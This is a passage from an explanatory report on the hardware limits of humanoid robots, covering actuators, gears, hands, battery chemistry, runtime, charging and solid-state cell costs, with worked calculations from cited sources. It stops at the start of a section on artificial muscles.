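# How fast could AI improve robot actuators, batteries and materials?

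## Which parts limit today's robots, and how does a better part reach a robot?

A humanoid robot is a battery-powered machine of roughly human shape, with arms, either legs or a wheeled base, and from about twenty to more than forty motor-driven joints. Companies in the United States, China and Europe are testing humanoids in factories and warehouses, mostly on narrow jobs like moving crates or loading other machines. Researchers and engineers now also use AI to develop robot parts, including to propose new battery materials and magnets, choose laboratory experiments, and shape gears and frames.

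Forecasts of powerful AI often assume that good robots will follow quickly. Whether batteries, motors and materials can improve that fast matters for jobs, war and policing.

The software that controls a robot is a separate problem. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, attributes the limited autonomy of current humanoids mainly to the immense effort of training them and the lack of training data. A better battery would not solve either problem. The focus here is on the parts, which matter even when the software is perfect, because software can't repair a worn-out knee gearbox.

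### One robot in pieces

The G1 is a civilian humanoid robot that the Chinese company Unitree sells from $16,000. It stands 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kg and has 23 joints in its basic version.

Its battery is a lithium pack with 13 cells in series and a capacity of 9,000 milliamp-hours. At the usual 3.6 volts per cell, the pack holds about 420 watt-hours, roughly as much as seven laptop batteries, and lasts about two hours. Inside each cell, ions travel between two electrodes through an electrolyte, which is a liquid in today's cells. The casing, wiring, cooling and protective electronics around the cells add weight but store no energy.

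Actuators make up most of the rest of the machine. An actuator turns stored energy into motion at a joint, and today it is usually an electric motor with a gearbox, sensors and electronics. The market research firm IDTechEx analysed more than 50 humanoids and prototypes. Power Systems Design's *Trends and Outlook for Actuators* (2026) reports its finding that a typical robot has 31 actuators, not counting the hands, and that these actuators account for about 56% of the robot's weight. In a robot as heavy as the G1, that would be nearly 20 kg.

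In the motor, current in copper coils produces a magnetic field that pulls a ring of permanent magnets round. The magnets are usually an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, which gives a strong field for its weight. More current produces more turning force, or torque, but the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque makes the motor heat up about four times as fast.

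Small electric motors spin fast and push weakly, while a knee has to move slowly and push hard. A gearbox trades speed for force. Engineers choose among three main kinds:

- Strain-wave gears (also called harmonic drives) use a thin steel cup that flexes as it turns. They are compact and have almost no play, but the flexing metal tires under heavy load.
- Planetary gears spread the load over several small wheels around a central one. They waste less energy and carry more torque, at the price of some play.
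- Cycloidal gears roll a lobed disc off-centre inside a ring. They take shocks well, but they cost a lot and vibrate at high speed.

RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) describes near-agreement among makers on strain-wave gears for arms and no agreement at all for legs.

Bearings let each joint turn under load with little friction. Some makers also use linear actuators, in which the motor turns a precision screw that pushes a rod, much as in a car jack. Screws of this quality need special grinding machines, and Bezold and colleagues say the limited supply of those machines slows expansion. The frame is typically aluminium or steel. Magnesium, titanium or fibre composites would make it lighter but more expensive.

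Hands are another limit. The specification of the $16,000 G1 lists no hand joints, and a three-fingered hand is an option on the costlier model. According to Bezold and colleagues, the most sophisticated hands on the market can make about 24 separate movements and easily cost more than $70,000. A hand also needs sensors that register touch and slip. Capacitive sensors, which measure how far a soft layer compresses, are sensitive but drift with humidity and temperature. Gel pads with a camera behind them give a very detailed picture of the contact, but they are bulky and wear out. The American robot maker Figure surveyed the market, concluded that existing touch sensors could not withstand real use, and built its own, which it claims can detect a force of three grams.

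Motors and gears have already improved a lot. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) credits stronger electric actuators and compact strain-wave gears with making human-sized robots practical. Older machines such as Honda's ASIMO needed large custom-built joints. The biggest limits now seem to be hands and touch, followed by the durability of gears and screws and the energy in the battery. Fraunhofer IPA's *Renaissance of hardware*, a summary of the white paper, ranks hands first. Bezold and colleagues tested two-legged humanoids in-house and found wear, heat build-up, wasted energy, poor dexterity and a notable loss of precision as the mechanics degraded. They give no figures from those tests, and they wrote the paper to interest European suppliers in the market, so the ranking is more informed opinion than measurement.

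### How to tell a good part from a bad one

The basic measure of a battery is specific energy, the energy it stores per kilogram, in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). Bezold and colleagues put the cells in current humanoids at about 200 Wh/kg. One kilogram of these cells could keep a 10-watt LED bulb lit for twenty hours, and the G1's 420 watt-hours would take about 2.1 kg of them. A whole pack always has a lower specific energy than its bare cells, and it isn't always clear which figure an advertisement quotes.

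A robot's battery has to deliver power quickly as well as store enough energy. When a robot catches itself in a stumble, dozens of motors draw a burst of power at once, on top of what its computers use. LG Energy Solution's *Humanoid robots are changing everyday life why do batteries matter* (2026) therefore lists both high power output and energy density as requirements, and also cites the shortage of space in the torso. LG sells these cells, but the engineering point is uncontroversial.

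For an actuator, the matching number is torque density, or turning force in newton-metres per kilogram. A newton-metre is about the twist of a 100-gram chocolate bar hanging from the end of a one-metre stick held level. *X2-N* (2026), a paper on a humanoid whose legs double as wheels, lists a 990-gram hip and knee actuator that reaches 120 newton-metres, or about 121 per kilogram. A 360-gram actuator in the same robot produces 20 newton-metres, or about 56 per kilogram. Both come from the same team and share a design style, yet the larger has about twice the torque density, so a comparison between makers means little unless the actuators are similar in size.

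Comparing the torque of two actuators means little unless both figures are peak torque or both are rated torque, the level an actuator can sustain. The open-source humanoid in *AGILOped* (2025) uses an actuator with a peak torque of 40 newton-metres and a rated torque of 18. A seller who quotes the peak instead of the rated torque makes the part look more than twice as strong.

Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, goes further and argues that torque figures are of little use to a buyer without a speed and a posture. An ankle pushing off in a normal walk turns at 8 to 12 radians per second (more than one revolution per second) and has to deliver its torque at that speed. A knee climbing stairs moves slowly but stays under load, so heat limits how long it lasts. Gearing adds a trade-off. Doubling the gear ratio doubles the torque at the joint, before friction, but quadruples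 the motor's inertia as felt by someone pushing on the limb. The leg becomes stronger, but also stiffer and slower to yield when it hits something. Sunbeam proposes a single score that accounts for all this, but the worked example is an imaginary robot, and the score has not yet been proven on real ones.

Efficiency is the share of the electricity that ends up as motion. The rest becomes heat, so an inefficient joint drains the battery faster and needs more cooling. Holding a weight still can use a lot of current while producing no motion, so endurance figures are useful. Honda's *Multi Fingered Hand* is specified at 50 newtons of fingertip force, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, for up to 150 seconds.

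Service life is how long a part keeps working within its specification. For batteries the usual measure is cycle life, the number of charges and discharges before capacity falls below a stated share of the original. Batteries also lose capacity with age even when unused, which is called calendar ageing. For mechanical parts the measure is movements or hours under load. Honda reports more than 450,000 durability cycles for its hand. A hand that grips something every ten seconds makes 2,880 grips in an eight-hour shift, so 450,000 cycles is about 156 shifts. Only 24,000 of the cycles involved lifting 5 kg, which is just over eight shifts. The hand survived the test, so its actual service life is unknown and may be much longer.

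### Why a heavy foot makes a heavy robot

Adding weight to one part of a robot makes other parts heavier too. If the foot gets heavier, the knee needs a bigger motor to lift it. The hip then has to swing both the heavier foot and the bigger knee motor. The battery has to power all the motors, and the legs have to carry the battery.

Where weight sits on a robot's leg matters as much as how much there is. Kumar, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling*, built a leg with a 0.30-metre thigh and a 0.28-metre shank. When a leg with those dimensions is held out horizontally, half a kilogram at the foot adds 1.4 newton-metres of torque at the knee and 2.8 at the hip. The same weight fixed 10 centimetres from the hip adds only 0.5 newton-metres at the hip. Distance matters even more when the leg swings fast, because inertia grows with the square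 of the distance from the joint.

Designers respond by placing the heavy parts near the body. In Kumar and colleagues' leg, which weighs about 6.1 kg, the thigh accounts for 4.07 kg, the shank for 0.70 kg, and the ankle and foot together for 0.30 kg. The ankle motors sit near the hip and drive the ankle through belts, gears and rods. When the foot strikes something, it behaves like an object of only 0.37 kg. The arm in *Fast Reflexive Grasping with a Proprioceptive Teleoperation Platform* (2022) also has about half its mass in the shoulder joint and only 8% in the lower arm and wrist. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a robot whose motor electronics sit in the torso, with cables running out to the joints. Belts and linkages add complexity, though, and Kumar and colleagues note that a slender shank bends more easily under load.

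A rough sum gives an idea of how much weight compounds. *Multimodal Hydrostatic Actuators for Wearable Robots* (2022) uses a scaling rule based on commercial electric motors:

motor mass (kg) ≈ 0.30 × torque (N·m)^0.71

By this rule, 10% more torque takes a motor about 7% heavier. Suppose a designer adds 1 kg of dead weight to a humanoid and wants it to move as briskly as before, so torque must rise in proportion to total weight. If actuators make up 56% of the robot's weight and get 0.71% heavier for each 1% of added torque, each extra kilogram requires 0.56 × 0.71, or about 0.4 kg, of additional actuator. That 0.4 kg is also load and requires another 0.16 kg, and so on, until the robot is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 kg, heavier. A bigger battery and a stronger frame would raise the total further.

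The calculation is crude because it treats a whole actuator as if it scaled like a bare motor, and it enlarges the elbows along with the knees. *Structure-Actuation Co-Design of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators* (2026) found a much smaller effect in real designs. Choosing the actuators again once their true masses were known changed the hardware mass by only 0.43% to 2.13%. But those were heavy-duty arms for a 100 kg payload, and the design process started from an estimate of 15 kg per actuator, so the designs probably already included much of the compounding. For a walking robot that carries its own battery, the multiplier is probably well above one, so adding or saving a kilogram in a motor or battery would change the robot's total mass by more than a kilogram.

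### From discovery to a working robot

A better material or design reaches a robot in six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Where most of the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A person or a program picks out a promising material or design | Thinking and computing |
| Laboratory sample | A laboratory makes a small amount and tests its basic properties | Making and measuring |
| Prototype | Engineers build the part at full size and try it in a robot | Thinking and making, by turns |
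| Qualification | The part goes through the tests it must pass before a manufacturer will put it in a product | Measuring and waiting |
| Factory and ramp-up | The manufacturer buys tools, builds a line and raises it from first output to full volume at acceptable yield | Making and waiting |
| Use in the field | Robots wear the part down in real work, and faults come back to the designers | Waiting and measuring |

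AI can most obviously help with discovering materials, since a computer can screen millions of candidates without anyone having to make them. Making one is harder. *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI across the sciences, calls for programs that propose materials a laboratory can synthesise, rather than idealised ones, and for closer links between prediction and experiment.

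The later stages are easier to picture with a real part. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* follows the pack of the company's third humanoid from design to production line. It stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours, and its casing doubles as part of the torso structure, which saves weight twice. Figure wanted a pack that would emit no flames even if one cell failed catastrophically, and getting there took a year of modelling, physical testing and redesign. For qualification the company first had to help a testing laboratory develop a suitable standard, because none existed for robot batteries, and then spent thousands of hours on a design that could pass its 23 primary tests. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, points out that some industry standards already treat anything above 1 kilowatt-hour as a large battery with stricter rules, and Figure's pack holds more than twice that. (Figure describes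 the certification as in process in one passage and as achieved in another.)

At the factory stage, Figure replaced slow machining with die-casting, stamping and moulding, which are cheap per piece but require expensive tools beforehand. It also spent a year assembling a network of suppliers for the whole robot. Figure says its first production line can make up to 12,000 robots a year, but this is a target and gives little evidence of how many it has built.

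All that effort went into a pack around a cell that already had its own safety certificates. A new cell chemistry would have to start at the top of the table, and extra money or machines would not shorten some of its steps. If one charge and discharge takes two hours, a thousand of them take 83 days. A laboratory that tests a hundred cells at once learns more but still waits 83 days. Engineers call the total time for steps that must follow one another serial time.

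A new part also needs years of field use, because some kinds of wear appear only in service. The humanoid industry has little of that experience so far. Unitree warns buyers that the industry is at an early stage of exploration, and its warranty on the basic G1 lasts eight months.

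## How much better can batteries get, and how much longer would robots run?

Most humanoids today work for two to four hours on a charge, while LG Energy Solution says a typical industrial shift lasts eight to twelve. Cells already on sale could extend a robot's running time by a third or more. Laboratory cells hold two to three times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary ones, but so far they wear out after a few charges or release their energy slowly. Running time depends at least as much on how much power the robot draws as on its cells. A robot that changes its own battery can already work through a whole shift.

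### The limit set by chemistry

A battery releases energy when the materials in its two electrodes react. The reaction sets a ceiling on specific energy:

specific energy (Wh/kg) = nFV ÷ (3,600 × M)

Here n is the number of electrons that each unit of the reaction sends round the circuit. F is Faraday's constant, 96,485 coulombs, the charge of one mole of electrons (a mole is a fixed, very large number of particles). V is the cell's voltage, and M is the mass of the reacting materials in kilograms per mole. Charge times voltage gives energy in joules, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to watt-hours.

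Lithium-sulphur has one of the higher ceilings. Two lithium atoms combine with one sulphur atom and give up one electron each, so n is 2. Two moles of lithium weigh 13.9 grams and a mole of sulphur weighs 32.1 grams, which makes 0.046 kg. At 2.15 volts:

2 × 96,485 × 2.15 ÷ (3,600 × 0.046) ≈ 2,500 Wh/kg

Okraschevski, Prill and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Matters*, give the same figure but call it overoptimistic, because it counts only the reactants. (Slightly higher figures, such as the 2,567 in *Comparing the suitability of Lithium ion, Lithium Sulfur and Lithium air batteries* (2016), fit the same sum at 2.2 volts.)

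Most of a real cell's weight takes no part in the reaction. *Practical Lithium–Sulfur Batteries* (Shakil, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions a 500 Wh/kg cell would have to meet. Applying them one at a time shows how far each lowers the ideal reaction's 2,500 Wh/kg. Side reactions consume lithium, so makers put in extra, ideally no more than double what the reaction needs. Doubling the lithium lowers the figure to about 1,900. Sulphur doesn't conduct electricity, so roughly 30% of its electrode has to be carbon and binder, which lowers the figure to about 1,600. The electrolyte lowers it most, to about 680, because even a lean 3 millilitres per gram of sulphur outweighs both electrodes together. The figure falls further because of the weight of the current-collecting metal foils, the separator between the electrodes and the pouch, and because some of the sulphur never reacts.

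Okraschevski and colleagues report a consensus that highly optimised lithium-sulphur cells could reach about 550 Wh/kg, twice their figure of about 275 Wh/kg for modern lithium-ion cells.

Lithium-ion cells have a lower ceiling because their lithium sits inside heavier host materials. In graphite, the usual anode (negative electrode), six carbon atoms hold one lithium ion. Muy, Hatzell and colleagues (2025), in *Solid-state batteries*, calculate from Faraday's constant that graphite can store 372 milliamp-hours of charge per gram, against 3,860 for pure lithium metal. Silicon holds about ten times as much as graphite, but it swells as it fills, which strains the cell and wears it out. Even a tenfold increase in the anode's capacity would improve the whole cell by far less, because the cathode (positive electrode), electrolyte and casing would weigh as much as before.

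Users can make a battery last longer by not draining it fully, but they then get less energy from each charge. *Product Portfolio* (2024), from the American silicon-anode cell maker Amprius, rates a 400 Wh/kg cell for 700 cycles if the user draws only 70% of the charge each time, which leaves 280 Wh/kg. Amprius' *Product Catalog* (2026) rates a 340 Wh/kg cell for 1,000 cycles at 90%, which leaves 306 Wh/kg. The 400 Wh/kg cell may therefore give a robot less energy per charge for the same battery weight, though the tests aren't quite alike. The older test ends when the cell has lost 10% of its capacity, and the newer one ends when it has lost 20%.

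### What the best cells deliver in 2026

Robots also need bursts of power. Cell makers quote how fast a cell can discharge as a C-rate. A full cell empties in an hour at 1C, in seven and a half minutes at 8C, and in ten hours at 0.1C.

Most humanoids use lithium-ion cells with a nickel-rich cathode. LG Energy Solution sells one such cell for long run times and another for short bursts of power. The second can discharge at 8C and recharge in about 15 minutes. Cells designed for high power store less energy for their weight. In slides that Amprius (2024) prepared for NASA, cells of the same size store up to 450 Wh/kg in the high-energy version and 370 Wh/kg in the 8C version.

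Amprius also makes a cylindrical silicon-anode cell that could replace a standard cell without a redesign of the product, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *New high capacity battery cell from Amprius targets LEVs, emerging applications* (2025). Electronics For You's *Silicon Anode Cell Reaches 500 Wh/kg On Standard Lines* reports that the company's next model should store 500 Wh/kg, with production cells due in late 2026. Its first markets are drones and high-altitude platforms. Shakil and colleagues put the ceiling for lithium-ion cells at about 350 Wh/kg. If Amprius's figures are right, that ceiling can apply only to cells with conventional anodes.

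Solid-state cells have a smaller lead than their reputation suggests. The American developer QuantumScape reports 301 Wh/kg for a sample cell, measured over a slow five-hour discharge, in *A First Look at the QSE-5 B Sample*. Amprius already sells a 340 Wh/kg cell. Muy and colleagues estimate that a cell with a solid electrolyte and a lithium-metal anode could store about 40% more energy per kilogram than a conventional cell and 70% more per litre, so it would save more space than weight. QuantumScape's sample stores 844 Wh/l, against 770 Wh/l for the Amprius cell. The Korean manufacturer SK On is aiming for 800 Wh/l at launch in 2029 and 1,000 Wh/l later, according to Electrek's *SK On's all-solid-state EV batteries will arrive ahead of schedule* (2025).

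The highest figures come from lithium-sulphur cells. *Ultra-lightweight rechargeable battery with enhanced gravimetric energy densities* (Kakiage, Yano and colleagues, 2024) describes one that stores 713 Wh/kg at 0.1C and 761 Wh/kg at 0.05C, well above the 550 Wh/kg that Okraschevski and colleagues consider realistic. The cell works only below 0.2C. The researchers bonded the sulphur to a polymer to stop it dissolving, drilled holes in the aluminium foam that collects the current, and cut the electrolyte to 28% of the cell's weight, from the usual 30 to 60%.

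| Cell | Stage | Wh/kg (cell) | Discharge rate | Cycle life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion, graphite anode | On sale | About 250 | Up to 8C in power versions | – | Muy and colleagues; LG Energy Solution |
| Silicon anode, pouch | On sale | 340 | Measured at 1C | 700 full cycles, or 1,000 at 90% depth | Amprius |
| Silicon anode, cylindrical | Customer evaluation in 2025 | 315 | 3C | 800 at 80% depth | Unmanned Systems Technology |
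| Silicon anode, next model | Production due late 2026 | 500 | 1C | – | Electronics For You |
| Semi-solid | In at least one robot | – | – | – | See below |
| Solid-state, lithium-metal anode | Sample | 301 | Measured at 0.2C | – | QuantumScape |
| Lithium-sulphur | Laboratory | 441 | – | 200, to 85% of capacity | Shakil and colleagues |
| Lithium-sulphur | Laboratory | 507 | – | 20, to about 90% of capacity | Shakil and colleagues |
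| Lithium-sulphur, polymer-bonded | Laboratory | 713 | 0.1C | 5 in the published test | Kakiage and colleagues |

A dash means the source gives no figure. At one charge per working day, the 441 Wh/kg lithium-sulphur cell would last less than a year and the 507 Wh/kg cell about a month. Shakil and colleagues attribute the short lives partly to sulphur compounds that dissolve in the electrolyte and drift to the lithium, and partly to the sulphur changing volume by about 80% as it reacts.

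Low power output may be the harder problem for a walking robot. A 3-kilowatt burst would take about 1 kg of Amprius's 8C cells, but more than 20 kg of Kakiage and colleagues' cells, even at their 0.2C limit. A small high-power battery could supply the bursts, but it would add weight and electronics.

### How much battery a shift needs

Runtime is the energy in the pack divided by the average power the robot draws. Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 carries 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts about two hours in motion, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (2026), so it draws about 1.15 kilowatts. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would need 9.2 kilowatt-hours, which is 37 kg of battery cells at 250 Wh/kg or 18 kg at 500. Casing and wiring add weight, so a finished pack that stored only 200 Wh/kg would weigh 46 kg.

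Those calculations leave out the power needed to carry the extra battery. Suppose the robot weighs 60 kg, including its current 9 kg pack. Its legs use more power as it gets heavier, but its computers and sensors don't. The table shows the pack weight needed to run for eight hours under three assumptions about how much of the power grows in proportion to the robot's weight.

| Specific energy of the pack | None of the power | Half of the power | All of the power |
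|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wh/kg | 37 kg | 49 kg | 81 kg |
| 500 Wh/kg | 18 kg | 20 kg | 22 kg |

The real figure probably lies between the last two columns, and the stronger motors and frame that a heavier pack requires would make it worse. At 250 Wh/kg, much of the added capacity is used to carry the pack itself. At 500 Wh/kg this hardly matters, so doubling the specific energy can cut the weight of an eight-hour pack by much more than half.

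The 1.15 kilowatts may be unusually high, though. Figure claims five hours from its own 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack, which averages 0.46 kilowatts. At that rate, eight hours would take 3.7 kilowatt-hours, or 15 kg of batteries at 250 Wh/kg, which a full-sized humanoid could plausibly carry. The much smaller Unitree G1 averages about 0.21 kilowatts. Unitree's larger H1 uses more than 0.2 kilowatts just standing still, since it lasts less than four hours on 0.864 kilowatt-hours, according to TrendForce. These runtimes come from makers and market analysts, not from a common test, and Figure's "five hours at peak performance" could mean many kinds of work. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists four hours of normal use for its 90 kg robot and two hours with heavy lifting, so the task alone can double power use.

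More efficient motion could therefore extend runtime as much as better chemistry. If the pack's weight stayed the same, raising energy density from 250 to 340 Wh/kg would extend Optimus's runtime from two hours to about 2.7, and 500 Wh/kg would extend it to four. Cutting its power to the level Figure claims would give five hours with today's cells. Some of that saving could come from more efficient motors and gears, and some from using wheels instead of legs. *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that humanoids on wheels typically carry more than 1.5 kilowatt-hours and run for over six hours, which implies that they draw roughly 0.25 kilowatts. Wheels can't climb stairs, but they would work in the many factories that have flat floors.

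A bigger pack must also fit into the torso without unbalancing a two-legged robot, according to GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands*. Robots with bigger packs may also be barred from homes, because the standards that set stricter rules for batteries above 1 kilowatt-hour typically restrict them to commercial and industrial use, according to Exponent. An eight-hour pack for Optimus would hold nine times that threshold.

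### Swapping, fast charging and cables

Boston Dynamics says Atlas takes three minutes to walk up to a station and change its own battery, and that the empty one charges in an hour and a half. With two hours of heavy lifting per battery, the robot would work 120 of every 123 minutes, or 98% of the time. One spare battery per robot is enough, because it finishes charging before the other runs down. If Atlas had to stop and charge instead, it would work 57% of the time. TrendForce lists two other American humanoids, Agility Robotics' Digit and Apptronik's Apollo, whose batteries can be changed without restarting the robot.

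Swapping batteries requires a station within reach, so it suits a warehouse better than a search through a damaged building. It also doesn't make the robot lighter.

Agility has since turned to fast charging. Its next model, Digit 5, should run for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, according to Fakti.bg's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours*. The previous model worked for only two minutes per minute of charging. With Digit 5's ratio of ten to one, a robot in use round the clock would work almost 22 hours a day, which fits Agility's target of more than 20. The first customers are due to get the robot in the first half of 2027, so no one outside the company has yet confirmed these figures in daily use.

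A robot on this schedule plugs in about 14 times a day, which uses up the battery's cycle life. If each were a full charge, a battery good for 1,000 cycles would last ten weeks. Nyobolt, which makes the cells, has not disclosed their capacity or specifications, and the economics of Digit 5 depend heavily on how many charges the cells survive. The charger also has to supply ten times the robot's average power, so a robot that averages half a kilowatt needs a 5-kilowatt charger.

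A power cable removes the energy limit. According to the anonymous web page *Boston Dynamics Atlas*, the first Atlas, in 2013, ran on a cable, and its 2016 successor had a battery life of about an hour. Cables remain reasonable for a robot that stays at one machine, but a robot that moves between workstations would drag its cable around people and equipment. In that case, a fixed arm is often cheaper.

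### Whether solid-state cells are worth the price

Ko Young-seok, head of product planning at SK On, argued for solid-state cells on commercial grounds at a forum in Seoul on 15 July 2026, according to TechRadar's *The 8-Hour challenge*. He said a lithium-ion battery is less than 2% of the cost of an industrial robot today and a solid-state battery could be around 8%. But he argued that buyers should compare the total cost of ownership, including spare packs, charging time and any extra robots needed while others charge.

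Even a much more expensive battery would add little to the cost of a whole robot. Take a robot that costs $50,000 to build, including a $1,000 battery. For a solid-state battery to make up 8% of the total, it would have to cost about $4,300, which would make the whole robot 6.5% more expensive. That increase is small if the robot would otherwise spend almost half its shift at a charger. The case for solid-state looks weak if the robot can swap batteries instead, because the extra $3,300 would buy three more lithium-ion packs and Atlas needs only one. The swapping station costs money as well, but several robots can share it.

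Ko also assumes that solid-state cells will let robots work a full shift. Replacing 250 Wh/kg cells with the same weight of QuantumScape's 301 Wh/kg cells would extend Optimus's running time from two hours to 2.4 and that of Figure's robot from five to six. Only a robot that already uses little power would reach eight hours this way.

The battery's share of a robot's cost is also uncertain. TechRadar cites a teardown that puts the Optimus Gen 2 pack at about $300 of $55,000 in hardware, and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that batteries make up 5 to 10% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If McKinsey is right, a fourfold rise in battery cost would make the robot 15 to 30% more expensive. Kikar HaShabbat's *המירוץ לסוללות מצב מוצק מתחמם*, an Israeli news report, gives solid-state prices of $600 to $800 per kilowatt-hour, or $1,400 to $1,800 for a pack of Optimus's size. Cars need at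 least twenty times as much battery, so battery makers see robots as an easier first market.

SK On plans to sell its first solid-state cell in 2028 and a second, with a different electrolyte, in 2029. Its Korean rival Samsung SDI is aiming for 2027. Forecasts of demand differ widely. SNE Research, which LG Energy Solution cites, expects robots to use 0.04 gigawatt-hours of solid-state batteries in 2030 and 76 gigawatt-hours in 2040. TrendForce expects humanoids alone to need more than 74 gigawatt-hours by 2035.

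Several Chinese companies say they already have robots with solid-state batteries. TrendForce names XPeng's IRON, GAC's GoMate and EngineAI's T800, and says their batteries run them for more than four hours. Figure claims to exceed that with ordinary cells. Zhu and Wang add SoftStone's Tianhe C1, though its battery is only semi-solid. They are sceptical of the trend, and write that some battery suppliers feature humanoids "more for storytelling than substance" and that most robot makers barely mention batteries when they launch a product.

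XPeng's claims show how hard these announcements are to check. UDN's *陸人形機器人商業化應用 固態電池是關鍵* reports the company's claim that IRON's battery is 30% lighter and holds 30% more energy, but doesn't name the battery it replaces. If both gains apply to the same pack, its specific energy rose by 86%. Starting from 250 Wh/kg, that would give about 460 Wh/kg, roughly 50% more than QuantumScape's sample. Either the old battery had a low specific energy or the two gains belong to different designs.

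The cells may also not be fully solid. XPeng has begun producing IRON's batteries, according to Playtech.ro's *Robotul umanoid care seamănă izbitor cu un om primește o baterie revoluționară*. Earlier Chinese reports suggested that the cells were a hybrid of solid and liquid, and XPeng has not disclosed enough about them for outsiders to tell. A draft Chinese standard of December 2025, described in Hankyung Magazine's *피지컬 AI 심장 될 ‘꿈의 배터리’*, would reserve the term "all-solid-state" for car batteries that lose no more than 0.5% of their weight when dried in a vacuum.

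## Why do electric motors still move robots, and could artificial muscles replace them?

Electric motors still move robots because they are fast, durable and easy to control, and because gears make up for their main weakness, low torque. An artificial muscle is a material or soft device that contracts or bends when given electricity, heat or pressure. Some kinds now match human muscle in power per kilogram, but most waste nearly all their energy or need thousands of volts. Artificial muscles will probably replace motors first in hands and small soft robots, and much later, if ever, in humanoid legs.

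### Why a motor gets hot while holding still

Two formulas explain much of what a motor does well and badly:

torque = k × I

heat = R × I²

A motor's torque is kI and the heat produced in its coils is I²R, where I is the current, R is the resistance of the copper coils, and k is a constant that depends on the magnets and windings. Neither formula includes speed. A robot holding a crate still at chest height does no mechanical work, but its shoulder motors still need current to produce torque, and all of that electricity turns into heat. This heating is why a motor's rated torque is lower than its peak torque. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots, adds that movements are late or incomplete when control software keeps commanding more torque than is available.

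Gears reduce the heat a motor produces when holding a load. Ignoring friction, a gear ratio of N cuts the torque the motor needs to 1/N, so the current falls to 1/N and the heat to 1/N². A 10:1 gearbox therefore cuts the heat to a hundredth, but the motor has to spin ten times as fast as the joint.

*Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) reports that a tiny motor used to flap a robot's wings delivers 263 watts per kilogram on its own, but only 0.29 newton-metres per kilogram. Adding a 25:1 plastic gearbox raises torque density to 3.45 newton-metres per kilogram and lowers power density to 127 watts per kilogram. Torque density rises twelvefold instead of 25-fold because friction takes 40% of the power and the gearbox adds roughly a quarter to the weight.

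### How much gearing a joint should have

Honda's ASIMO, introduced in 2000, used strain-wave gears, which typically have high ratios but are hard to turn when something pushes back on the joint. *Functional Evaluation of a Force Sensor-Controlled Upper-Limb Power-Assisted Exoskeleton* measured how easily an outside force could turn different gears. The strain-wave gear took 1.17 newton-metres to start moving and passed on 54.6% of the energy, while three planetary stages with a combined ratio of 100:1 took 0.21 newton-metres and passed on 67.4%.

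The motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. At 100:1, a foot that hits the ground has to accelerate the equivalent of 10,000 times the rotor's inertia, and the gear teeth absorb the impact. Some designers put a spring between the gearbox and the limb. The spring cushions shocks, and its deflection shows how much torque the joint is transmitting, but the control software has to handle the extra bounce. Very high ratios can also cause overheating. *Oncilla robot* (2018) reports that an earlier small four-legged robot, with a ratio above 300:1, overheated when its legs made large movements four times a second. The motors probably used much of their torque to speed up and reverse their own rotors.

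A quasi-direct drive combines a large, flat motor with little gearing. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) puts the upper limit on the gear ratio at 10:1, while *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) gives a typical range of 5:1 to 15:1. *X2-N* applies the term to actuators with ratios from 16:1 to 72:1, so the label alone is a poor guide to the gear ratio. Low friction allows a good estimate of joint torque from the motor current, without the costly torque sensors that strain-wave drives usually need. Sunbeam lists a bigger motor and more heat as the drawbacks.

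*AGILOped* compares two planetary actuators that both peak at 40 newton-metres. One has a 7:1 gear ratio and weighs 1.1 kg, and the other has a 36:1 ratio and weighs half as much. The team chose the lighter one, and says alternatives such as Unitree's A1 cost about twice as much for 80% of the peak torque. The designers of *AthenaZero*, a robot built for fast arm movements, kept gear ratios at or below 10:1 because they wanted arms that yield easily.

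A linear actuator can use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers between a central screw and a nut spread the load over many contacts. Without friction, a screw that advances 5 millimetres per turn would convert 1 newton-metre of motor torque into about 1,260 newtons of force (2π ÷ 0.005). If the actuator's rod pushes on a lever 4 centimetres from the knee's axis, the knee gets about 50 newton-metres, the same as from a 50:1 gearbox.

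| Drive | Torque density | Shocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ratio gearbox | About 73 N·m/kg for the 36:1 actuator above | The gears take the impact unless a spring cushions it | Small motor, but strain-wave versions often need torque sensors |
| Quasi-direct drive | About 36 N·m/kg for the 7:1 actuator above | The joint yields and the motor turns | Simple gears, but a larger motor |
| Planetary roller screw | Depends on the lever it pushes | Strong, but yields little | High, because the threads need precision grinding |

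The torque densities come from one pair of products and are based on peak torque. The 990-gram actuator in *X2-N* reaches 121 newton-metres per kilogram with a 16:1 gear ratio, more than either product, so gear ratio alone doesn't determine torque density.

Boston Dynamics' earlier Atlas robot did backflips with hydraulic actuators, which use pressurised oil to produce a lot of power for their weight. According to *Comparative Analysis of High-Torque-Density Permanent Magnet Motors*, the industry then moved to electric motors because hydraulics were noisy, complicated to maintain and energy-inefficient. To replace motors, artificial muscles will also have to do well on noise, maintenance and efficiency, since high power per kilogram wasn't enough to keep hydraulics in use.

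### Five kinds of artificial muscle

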